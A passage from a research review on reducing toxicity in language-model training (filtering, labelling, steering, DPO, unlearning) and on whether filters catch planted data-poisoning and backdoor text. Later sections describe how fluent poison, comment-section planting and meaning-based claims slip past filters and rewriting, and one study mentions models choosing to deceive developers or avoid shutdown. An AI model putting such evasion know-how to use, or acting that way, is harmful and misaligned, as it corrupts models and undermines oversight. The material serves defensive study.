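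The filtered models inherited the classifier's bias. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made predictions worse for both, but more for women. It also worsened predictions more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. A filtered model has more trouble writing about these groups, even favourably.

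Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, to study several choices in preparing a corpus, including toxicity filters. They measured the models' toxic output, and also how well the models recognised toxic text and answered questions after fine-tuning on those tasks. The table gives percentage changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Text removed from C4 | Share kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
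|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Pages with blocklisted words | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |
| The least toxic 8% | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The mildest filter did not reduce toxic output, and the strictest halved it but removed 39% of the corpus. With the strictest filter, scores fell in all seven groups of question-answering tests, by between 0.3% for academic questions and 4.4% for questions based on web text. The blocklist removed 21% of the corpus to achieve roughly what the classifier achieved by removing 14%.

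Recognition of toxic text declined mainly on the hardest examples. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% on the final round of DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless statements written to mislead classifiers. It fell by less than two points on two other tests. A company that wants a model for content moderation might therefore prefer more toxic text in its training data, as Longpre and colleagues recommend.

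The researchers also found that a quality filter, which keeps text resembling Wikipedia and books, made models more toxic. Books are well written but often contain profanity and sex. When they removed books from another corpus, the Pile, toxic output fell by 6%. A quality filter and a toxicity filter in the same pipeline can therefore work against each other.

### Rewriting and labelling toxic text

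*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes one way to paraphrase toxic text. A large model rewrites the text, while a small model trained on toxic text identifies words that are likely to be toxic, so that the large model can be made less likely to choose them. The rewritten corpus was less toxic and kept most of its original meaning, and models trained on it were less toxic too.

Some toxic sentences cannot be rewritten politely. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rephrase toxic sentences. The model refused some of them, and still refused a portion after the researchers changed the instructions, so the researchers dropped those sentences. Other sentences have no polite version with the same meaning, such as a comment that consists entirely of an insult.

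Labelling leaves the text as it is and marks which parts are toxic. Prabhumoye and colleagues, at Nvidia, tried two kinds of label. In their MEDA method, a passage with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more begins with "toxicity: 0.5", and one that scores below 0.1 begins with "toxicity: 0.1". In INST, the label is a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." Both methods leave some passages unlabelled so that the model also learns from ordinary text. Users of the finished model put the non-toxic label in front of the prompt.

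The researchers compared these methods with deleting every passage that scored 0.5 or more, about 4% of the corpus, and putting non-toxic passages in their place. Averaged over models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, deletion lowered the probability of a toxic continuation by 17%, MEDA by 54% and INST by 61%. The gap was similar with 8.3 billion parameters, where deletion lowered the probability by 20% and INST by 70%. None of the methods noticeably reduced scores on standard benchmarks.

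Most of the benefit depends on the label in the prompt. Without it, INST's reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, well below that of deletion. So training with labels doesn't make a model much less toxic in general, but it lets users ask for non-toxic text. The same labels would let someone ask for toxic text, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) uses both methods as baselines for a different approach, which trains a model on toxic text and then shifts its internal activations during generation to steer it away from toxic output.

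### Adding examples of good behaviour

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering, rewriting and labelling in one 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their main concern was a model that helps with harmful requests, so their results are only indirect evidence about abusive language. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using two classifiers and taking the higher score so as to miss as little as possible. They then treated the text according to its score:

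- They kept text with a score of 0.
- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explained the sensitive subject. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- Text with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. A model then turned these dialogues into educational articles about why the request was wrong, which the researchers call moral education.
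- In passages that remained unsafe, they inserted a special warning marker at 5% of the positions. While the finished model writes, a program can look one token ahead and discard the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

To see what each part contributed, Maini and colleagues gave the models ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Safety training alone brought the attack success rate close to zero in all the models, but the harmless fine-tuning undid much of that reduction in the conventionally trained model. The rates below were measured after this fine-tuning.

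| Pre-training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| Complete method, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Filtering alone left the model slightly worse off than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible and fits the decline that Longpre and colleagues measured in models' ability to recognise toxic text. But a corpus restricted to the safest text is also less varied, and the gap is only five percentage points. The later improvements are larger and all in the same direction.

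The complete method did not noticeably lower scores on nine standard benchmarks. It is less clear whether it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The paper's introduction mentions a modest effect, but the results section, based on 300 harmless requests, reports none.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found an even greater advantage in adding good examples. They studied misalignment rather than toxicity, testing whether a model would choose actions such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, and replaced those documents with other text. For another, they kept everything and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice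 and behaves well.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 45% of test questions, the filtered model in 31%, and the model with added documents in 9%. Tice and colleagues had written the documents around the situations in those questions, so a separate set of questions gives a fairer test. The rates on that set were 40%, 22% and 6%, in the same order. After post-training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was still 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with added documents. Filtering and adding documents together worked about as well as adding documents alone.

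Toxicity may not work the same way. The test questions had only two possible answers, and choosing the better one is easier than staying civil throughout a long conversation. Still, in both papers, filtering helped less than showing the model what to do instead.

### What filtering costs in ability

Longpre and colleagues suggest that their filtered models answered questions worse partly because they had less text to learn from. The kind of text removed may also matter, since question answering improved by 1.7% when they removed the least toxic 8% of C4 but declined by 0.7% when they removed the most toxic 5%. The toxic documents may have been more informative, as they were longer and more closely resembled well-edited text. However, the researchers trained only one model for each filter, and results improved in some subjects and worsened in others, so differences this small could be due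 to chance.

Prabhumoye and colleagues' results support the original suggestion. When they replaced toxic passages with harmless ones, benchmark scores held steady and the models became 2.5% better at detecting biased language. When they deleted 2.5% of documents without replacing them, benchmark scores fell by 1% and bias detection by 8%. The comparison is imperfect because they replaced passages but deleted whole documents. Still, replacement seems to avoid most of the performance loss from a light filter, and it is easy when clean text is plentiful. Tice and colleagues also replaced the text they filtered out, and their filtered model averaged 48% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

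A severe filter harms the model's predictions much more. The model that Welbl and colleagues trained on 22% of C4 predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50% to 35%. Its perplexity rose from about 10 to 12 on the least toxic documents and from about 14 to 34 on the most toxic. Some of that second increase is intended, because a model that assigns abuse a low probability is less likely to write it.

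More precise removal could reduce the side effects of filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, the models kept more of their other abilities than with document filtering. Token filtering also became more effective as models grew, and the largest filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Abuse may be harder to isolate than medical vocabulary, because a sentence can be insulting without containing any insulting word.

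For a base model, a light filter with replacement text is worth using. It has almost no effect on ability and modestly reduces toxic output, by about a sixth in the experiments of Prabhumoye and colleagues. Halving toxic output required removing well over a third of the corpus, and even the most heavily filtered model in these experiments often continued abuse that somebody else had started. Welbl, Longpre, Prabhumoye and their colleagues did not turn their models into assistants, so their results don't show how much of the benefit would remain after post-training.

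## Is toxicity better removed from the data or suppressed in the trained model?

If a developer plans to suppress toxic output after pre-training, leaving some toxic text in the corpus can produce a less toxic model than removing it. The evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments on models with about a billion parameters. The benefit lasts only as long as the suppression does, and researchers who have examined the internals of models treated this way find that they can still produce abuse.

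### Training on 4chan

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard, studies how toxic training text affects a model that is also treated after training. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, on the same amount of clean text from C4, so that no version could do worse for lack of it. They then varied the share of added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. The corpora contained 20 to 26 billion tokens, and each version was trained twice with different random seeds.

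Untreated models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data increased, up to 20%, with no visible loss of ability. Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, and all scored between 31% and 33% on MMLU. Guessing would score 25%, so the test could have shown only a small loss. Models trained on more 4chan text were also better at recognising toxic text, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues' findings from filtering C4.

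### Why a rare concept is hard to isolate

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A model has many more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

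E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept shares its direction with nothing else, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another concept. If N concepts share M dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more.

Pushing the activations a distance α along the toxicity direction also moves them α × (v(toxicity) · v(j)) along the direction of concept j. If the toxicity direction overlaps with the direction for medical vocabulary, for example, suppressing toxicity also disturbs how the model represents medical vocabulary.

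The researchers tested how entanglement depends on the data by training a toy model with four dimensions on 12 artificial sequences, some rarer than others. The minimum possible overlap in this setup is 0.43. The rare sequences were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added examples, approaching the common sequences' level of about 0.8.

Li and colleagues used probes on OLMo-1B rather than measuring entanglement. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic. They were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, and more of them were highly accurate. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) gives some independent support. It found that the more often a pair such as France and Paris occurred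 together in the training text, the more likely the model was to represent their relation in a simple linear form. That result concerns facts, though, and models may represent abuse differently.

### How steering works

Steering shifts a model's activations while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention:

1. They ran labelled toxic and harmless texts through the model and recorded the activations of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. OLMo-1B has 384 of them.
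2. They trained a probe on each head. The probe supplies a toxicity direction for that head.
3. They selected the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, since a shift along a poorly identified direction would do damage for little benefit.
4. Each time the model generated a token, they shifted the activations of those heads away from toxicity. They tried three strengths: weak, medium and strong.

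Accurate probes don't guarantee that steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that simple steering has no effect when a concept is present in the activations but its direction does not line up with the model's output. The higher probe accuracy in the 4chan models is therefore encouraging, but the steering results test more directly whether toxicity can be suppressed.

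### Does toxic training data give a better trade-off?

Li and colleagues gave the models prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on ordinary web text, where lower is better. "Prompt" means an instruction to be respectful, and DPO (direct preference optimization) is a common form of preference training.

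| Training text | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
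| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained with toxic text starts out worse than the clean model but ends up much better under strong steering. Its perplexity also rises more, from about 14 to 25, compared with about 13 to 18 for the clean model.

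Li and colleagues claim the best trade-off between low toxicity and preserved ability. A fair test of this compares models with similar losses:

- At a loss of about 2.64, the claim holds. Weak steering gives much lower toxicity on ToxiGen with the toxic training data, and somewhat lower toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.
- At about 2.72, DPO works far better on the model trained with toxic text. That model also beats the clean one with medium steering, though only barely on ToxiGen.
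- At about 2.86, the two tests disagree. The toxic training data still helps greatly on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but on RealToxicityPrompts the clean model scores slightly lower (13.3 against 14.3).
- At 3.23, there is no clean model to compare with. Li and colleagues did not steer one that hard.

The labelling methods MEDA and INST had losses of 2.71 and 2.73, and weak steering of the 10% model beat both on both tests at a lower loss. The claim is therefore well supported for light suppression, but much less so for heavy suppression. DPO scored lower on RealToxicityPrompts than medium steering, also at a lower loss, which suggests that the choice of training text matters more than steering in particular. Supervised fine-tuning benefited much less, scoring 25.8 with the 10% model and 28.0 with the clean one.

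Adding more toxic text to the training data helped only up to a point. Steered models were least toxic when 10% of the data came from 4chan, and DPO worked best at 10 to 15%. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model because it had done best on ToxiGen, so its score on that test overstates its performance.

The entanglement explanation also has a problem, because strong steering raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61, against 0.28 for the clean model. If toxicity were easier to isolate in the 10% model, steering should do less damage to its other abilities. But the same strength setting may move the activations further in one model than in the other, so the table neither refutes nor confirms the explanation.

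Another limit is that Perspective was the only scorer, and a model trained on 4chan may well have learned coded insults that Perspective misses. The DPO comparison is also weak for the clean model, because the researchers used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, rather than pairs chosen to discourage abuse. The models are also tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right proportion by experiment.

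They also tested resistance to GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, GCG succeeded on about 80% of requests in both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% in the clean model and 38.5% in the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance.

Tice and colleagues say these findings are consistent with their own, and note that many of their invented documents show an AI considering a bad action before rejecting it. The agreement is only partial, because filtering alone also improved their models. They expect filtering to remain useful for dangerous technical knowledge, where the aim is to keep the model from learning it at all.

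Newer methods limit the rise in perplexity that steering causes by steering less often or less strongly. In *GAPS* (2026), methods that steered only when the context was toxic gave lower perplexity than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. *CausalDetox* (2026) reports that moderate steering lowered toxicity while perplexity stayed stable, and that only aggressive settings raised perplexity.

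### What preference training leaves behind

Li and colleagues based their idea partly on a finding that preference training doesn't remove a model's ability to write abuse. They reasoned that if the ability will remain anyway, it may be better to give the model a clear concept of toxicity that developers can control.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. When a neuron in this model is active, it adds a fixed pattern to the activations, and some of these patterns make swear words and insults more likely. The researchers found the neurons whose patterns best matched a toxicity probe. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3.

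Training hardly changed the toxic patterns or any other set of parameters, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between the versions before and after (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons were less likely to activate. When Lee and colleagues made just seven of those neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score returned to 0.458 and perplexity did not rise. The published version of the paper also covers the larger Llama2-7b.

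Later work disputes part of the mechanism but confirms the main conclusion. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. They set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels and left the rest of the model unchanged, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, for a modest net reduction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might expose them.

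Yang and colleagues also found that DPO can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B it halved the toxicity score, from 0.50 to 0.24, but roughly doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text, from about 7 to 15. They then achieved the same toxicity score without any training, by changing the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, and perplexity stayed at about 7. Their method did worse than DPO on another measure of quality, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real Wikipedia text. It scored 0.196, compared with 0.221 for DPO and 0.225 for the original model.

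### Training against toxic tokens

A developer can also keep toxic text in the corpus and train the model not to imitate it. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, do this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training text counted for slightly more. The method gives each token t in the corpus a score:

s(t) = (g(toxic) − g(safe))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(t).

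Here ∇log p(t) is the change in the parameters that would make the model more likely to predict t. One g term is the average change that would make it more likely to write a set of toxic continuations, and the other is the same average for a set of harmless ones. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. A high score means that learning to predict this token also makes the model more likely to write toxic text. Subtracting the harmless term keeps common words such as "the" from scoring highly.

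Coalson and colleagues take tokens from the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents where these are most concentrated, and add the tokens next to them. They stop when they have selected 2% of the corpus. The model then trains on

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + Σ log p(selected tokens),

so it earns a lower loss by predicting the ordinary tokens well and the selected ones badly.

Using a simpler influence score to delete whole examples instead worked poorly. Removing 10% of the corpus lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of it lowered toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

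The main comparison used models of up to a billion parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text repeated four times. Toxicity in the table is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In RAD, a second model adjusts the next-token probabilities as the first model writes. All figures are for Pythia-1B.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
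|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 0.458 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Removing documents that a classifier scores as toxic | 0.375 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.162 | not given | 52.2% |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.118 | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-GUIDE reduced toxicity much more than DPO or filtering, but it also reduced fluency the most. Perplexity rose by 19% here and by 29% in Llama-3.2-1B, but by only 4% in the smallest model. Coalson and colleagues attribute the increase to the short training run and expect it to shrink with more data, which they lacked the resources to test. In this comparison, ordinary filtering reduced toxicity more than DPO did and did not raise perplexity.

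The same classifier, Detoxify, selected the toxic continuations for IF-GUIDE and scored the results. When scored by a different classifier, trained to detect implicit abuse such as stereotypes, IF-GUIDE reduced toxicity from 0.548 to 0.245, compared with 0.401 for DPO and 0.404 for filtering. IF-GUIDE still had the largest reduction, but it was about twofold, compared with fivefold on Detoxify.

The method also works on models that have already been trained. Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with the same loss and reduced toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, while perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%. This is the best evidence in the paper for intervening after pre-training, since a similar reduction during pre-training had harmed fluency far more.

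The internal differences between the IF-GUIDE and DPO models fit what Lee and colleagues found. On prompts where the original model was about to write a toxic word, the DPO model's internal predictions favoured toxic words as strongly as the original's did until the last three layers. In the IF-GUIDE model, the average probability of those words never exceeded 0.4% in any layer. GCG attacks succeeded about half as often against a model trained with IF-GUIDE as against the original or the DPO model.

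One of Coalson and colleagues' own tests suggests that their IF-GUIDE model has a toxic direction, although they say their models lack such directions. They computed the difference between the model's activations on toxic and harmless prompts, then shifted its final-layer activations along that difference. Shifting them one way had no effect, but shifting them the other way raised toxicity to the maximum. The model seems to have learned what to avoid, and reversing what it learned makes its output toxic.

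### Unlearning toxic output

Unlearning is meant to remove a model's ability to produce toxic text, but methods designed for dangerous knowledge do this badly. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) first tried a method like RMU, which trains a model so that its activations on unwanted text point in a random direction. Toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%. They then trained probes at different depths of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the toxicity direction changes considerably from layer to layer, so a change at one layer leaves toxicity intact at others.

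Their own method trains a probe at each of nine layers and adjusts the model until its activations on toxic text have no component along any of the nine directions. This reduced toxicity by 6% to 24% in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To weigh the reduction against lost ability, they multiply two numbers:

score = (1 − toxicity) × (MMLU accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

The second factor is zero for a model that only guesses. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models. Atil and colleagues did not measure fluency, and a model could answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions well but still write clumsily.

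*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) reports larger reductions in smaller models. Its method, REPO, uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same prompt. A small classifier predicts from the activations at each token whether the continuation is toxic. The language model is trained to make the classifier fail while keeping its original predictions on the non-toxic text. If training succeeds completely, the model's final activations contain no sign of toxicity that later computation could use.

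The table compares REPO with DPO, RMU, NPO and circuit breakers. It shows Gemma-2B's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts before and after fine-tuning the treated model on ten toxic examples. NPO lowers the probability of unwanted text without offering a preferred alternative, and circuit breakers disrupt the activations associated with harmful output.

| Method | Toxicity | After ten toxic examples | MMLU |
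|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.486 | not given | 41.8% |
| REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 42.2% |
| DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 42.2% |
| RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 41.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.402 | 41.8% |
| NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 42.3% |

None of the methods noticeably reduced MMLU scores. REPO also reduced fluency very little where the researchers measured it in detail, raising perplexity from 28.0 to 28.2 in the smallest GPT-2 model. RMU again did poorly, and after the ten examples its model was more toxic than the original.

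REPO was only a little better than DPO before any attack, but it held up better afterwards. Ten toxic examples undid about 15% of REPO's reduction in Gemma-2B and 25% of DPO's. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were 29% and 46%. Under a strengthened form of GCG, the toxicity of GPT-2 medium rose from 0.224 to 0.660 after DPO but barely changed after REPO. In Gemma-2B, however, toxicity after DPO rose only from 0.244 to 0.269 under the same attack. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues present REPO as erasing toxicity where other methods only suppress it. The erasure is incomplete, since ten examples could bring part of the toxicity back, and these experiments do not show that REPO works on models larger than 2 billion parameters.

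The choice between removing and suppressing therefore depends a good deal on who will run the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can apply steering to every reply, and a modest amount of toxic training text may then help. Someone who downloads a model can leave the steering out, and the model trained on 10% toxic text was clearly more abusive without steering. Suppression through fine-tuning is harder to discard but weakens with further training. For a model that others will download and adapt, lightly filtering the training data and then applying a method such as REPO looks safer than adding toxic text, though none of these researchers tested that combination.

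## Can filtering find text that an attacker has planted?

Filters remove planted text fairly well when it is strange, but they often miss it when it is fluent. Ordinary quality filters discard most web pages that contain planted text, but they discard similar clean pages almost as often. Detectors designed for poisoning have found every planted example in some small fine-tuning datasets and hardly any in others. Their developers have not yet shown that these detectors work on a corpus the size of the web.

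### Why planted text can look innocent

A classifier can usually recognise an insulting post from the post alone, but planted text may be harmful only in quantity. If a kettle manufacturer publishes 1,000 invented product comparisons, each one resembles a genuine review, and a filter that scores documents one at a time can't detect how many there are. Hu and colleagues warn that poison written as ordinary prose leaves "little signal" for filters that search for known patterns or anomalies.

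Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether filters could find 100 poisoned examples mixed into 5,040 harmless ones in a mathematics dataset for fine-tuning. The poison made the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions, but each example looked like normal training material. A language model that checked every example for relevance, safety and privacy found 4% of the poison. They also tried three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag text that differs from it. Most configurations found none of the poison. The best one found 39% of it, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

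Another idea is to discard the training examples that are hardest for a model to predict. Wan and colleagues suggested this in 2023 because models seemed to learn ordinary examples sooner than poisoned ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested it on fine-tuning data that taught a model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the hardest half of the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as much as discarding half at random. The paper's explanation is that the model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned examples weren't especially hard to predict.

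Filters do better when the poison makes the language unusual. Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *BhashaGuard*, poisoned 10% of the data used to fine-tune Hindi text classifiers, then removed every sentence with a higher perplexity than 95% of clean sentences. With the scoring model that worked best against each attack, the average attack success rate fell from 53% to 23% for rare-word triggers and from 62% to 26% for whole-sentence triggers. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary misclassifications. But a different scoring model worked best for each attack, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The threshold also removes about 5% of clean text by design.

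### Looking for 250 documents among 260 million

Suppose a corpus contains 260 million documents, and an attacker has planted 250 of them, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. The developer has a very good filter, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

- The filter catches 0.99 × 250, or about 248 planted documents, and misses two or three.
- It also flags 0.01 × 259,999,750, or about 2.6 million innocent documents.

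Only about one flagged document in 10,500 is poisoned. Reading every flagged document, at a minute each, would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. The false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million for even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

However, the developer doesn't need to read the flagged documents. Deleting them all removes 1% of the corpus and leaves two or three planted documents, far too few to create this backdoor. Filtering can therefore work even when precision (the share of flagged documents that are really bad) is too low for an investigation. The deletions could still affect some kinds of text more than others, as they do with toxicity filters. A filter for planted product claims would probably delete a large share of honest reviews.

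Recall is the harder requirement. If the attacker plants 1,000 documents, the filter must catch more than 75% of them to leave fewer than 250. It must catch more than 90% to leave fewer than 100, the number that was too few for this backdoor to work.

Average recall can also be misleading. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A detector with 90% recall across ten attacks might have caught every document from nine and none from the tenth.

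### What ordinary curation removes

Developers already apply many filters to web pages for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* gives the best estimate of how much planted text these filters remove. It covers text that outsiders post in websites' public comment sections.

Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they edited only the saved copies, replacing comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open pre-training corpus. The table shows the share of pages that passed each step, out of those that reached it.

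| Step | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Extracting plain text, with the planted comment still in it | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| Check that the page is in English | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three steps together kept 5.5% of the pages whose planted comment had survived extraction. Including extraction, about 4% of the pages passed, so about 40 of every 1,000 planted comments would remain. A filter that removes duplicate pages made no further difference.

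The filters removed most comment pages whether or not someone had tampered with them, keeping only 7.2% of pages with natural comments, so their apparent recall of 96% did not come from detecting poison. If 1% of the comment pages had carried planted text before filtering, nearly 0.8% of the remaining comment pages would have carried it afterwards. The number of poisoned pages falls mainly because the corpus shrinks, so a developer who collects more pages to make up the loss will collect more poisoned ones too.

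Multiplying all the steps gives 0.13% of the pages in the crawl, if someone planted a comment on every page with a comment section. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The estimate is probably too high. In a larger count of comment pages, fewer than a quarter accepted posts from people without an account, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show how the site protects against automated posting. Other developers may crawl and filter differently.

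Graf and colleagues relate their estimate to the finding that 250 documents can be enough to create a backdoor. Those documents were many times the length of a planted comment and consisted almost entirely of planted text. It is not known whether 250 short comments scattered through long pages would have the same effect.

The choice of extraction tool can stop attackers from planting text through advertisements. The same researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, the advertisers' text still didn't appear in the page's own text. Nobody designed this as a defence, and a change in how sites display advertisements could undo it.

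Ordinary filters can also remove all of an attack's text if nobody has tried to disguise it. *Winter Soldier* (2025) studied a backdoor planted during pre-training, and a standard quality classifier from Nvidia rated every poisoned document as low quality. The paper also suggests a perplexity filter, but this is less convincing because the poison had an average perplexity of 8.6 under a Llama model, not far above the 7 or so that Llama-3.1-8B gives Wikipedia text. The researchers did not try to hide the poison, so their result is little evidence of how well filters would work against an attacker who tests documents against public filters beforehand.

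### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. They added four kinds of poison to pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They tested each kind of poison on 257 to 310 pages.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share that survived |
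|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by an unsafe answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company's product is better | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroys poison that depends on exact characters, because paraphrasing changes the wording, but it mostly keeps poison that depends on meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. For the unsafe answers, the trigger nearly always disappeared, but the unsafe content survived in 70% of cases. Rewriting had turned most of these documents from backdoor poison into ordinary harmful text, which a toxicity filter has some chance of catching.

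GPT-4o mini was not instructed to look for poison, but *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) uses rewriting as a deliberate defence. It tells the rewriting model that an attacker has altered the text and instructs it to remove any false information, manipulation or propaganda. This should help with open hostility and obvious falsehoods. But to remove a false claim that one airliner is more reliable than another, the model would need accurate information about both, and a model trained on earlier copies of the web might have learned the same falsehood.

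### Do planted claims change the finished model?

Graf and colleagues also tested whether the claims that get through filtering affect a model. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, on about 40 tokens per parameter, and mixed in a fixed share of text that favoured one company over a rival. They used three pairs of rivals, including Boeing and Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the planted choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did this 51% to 57% of the time.

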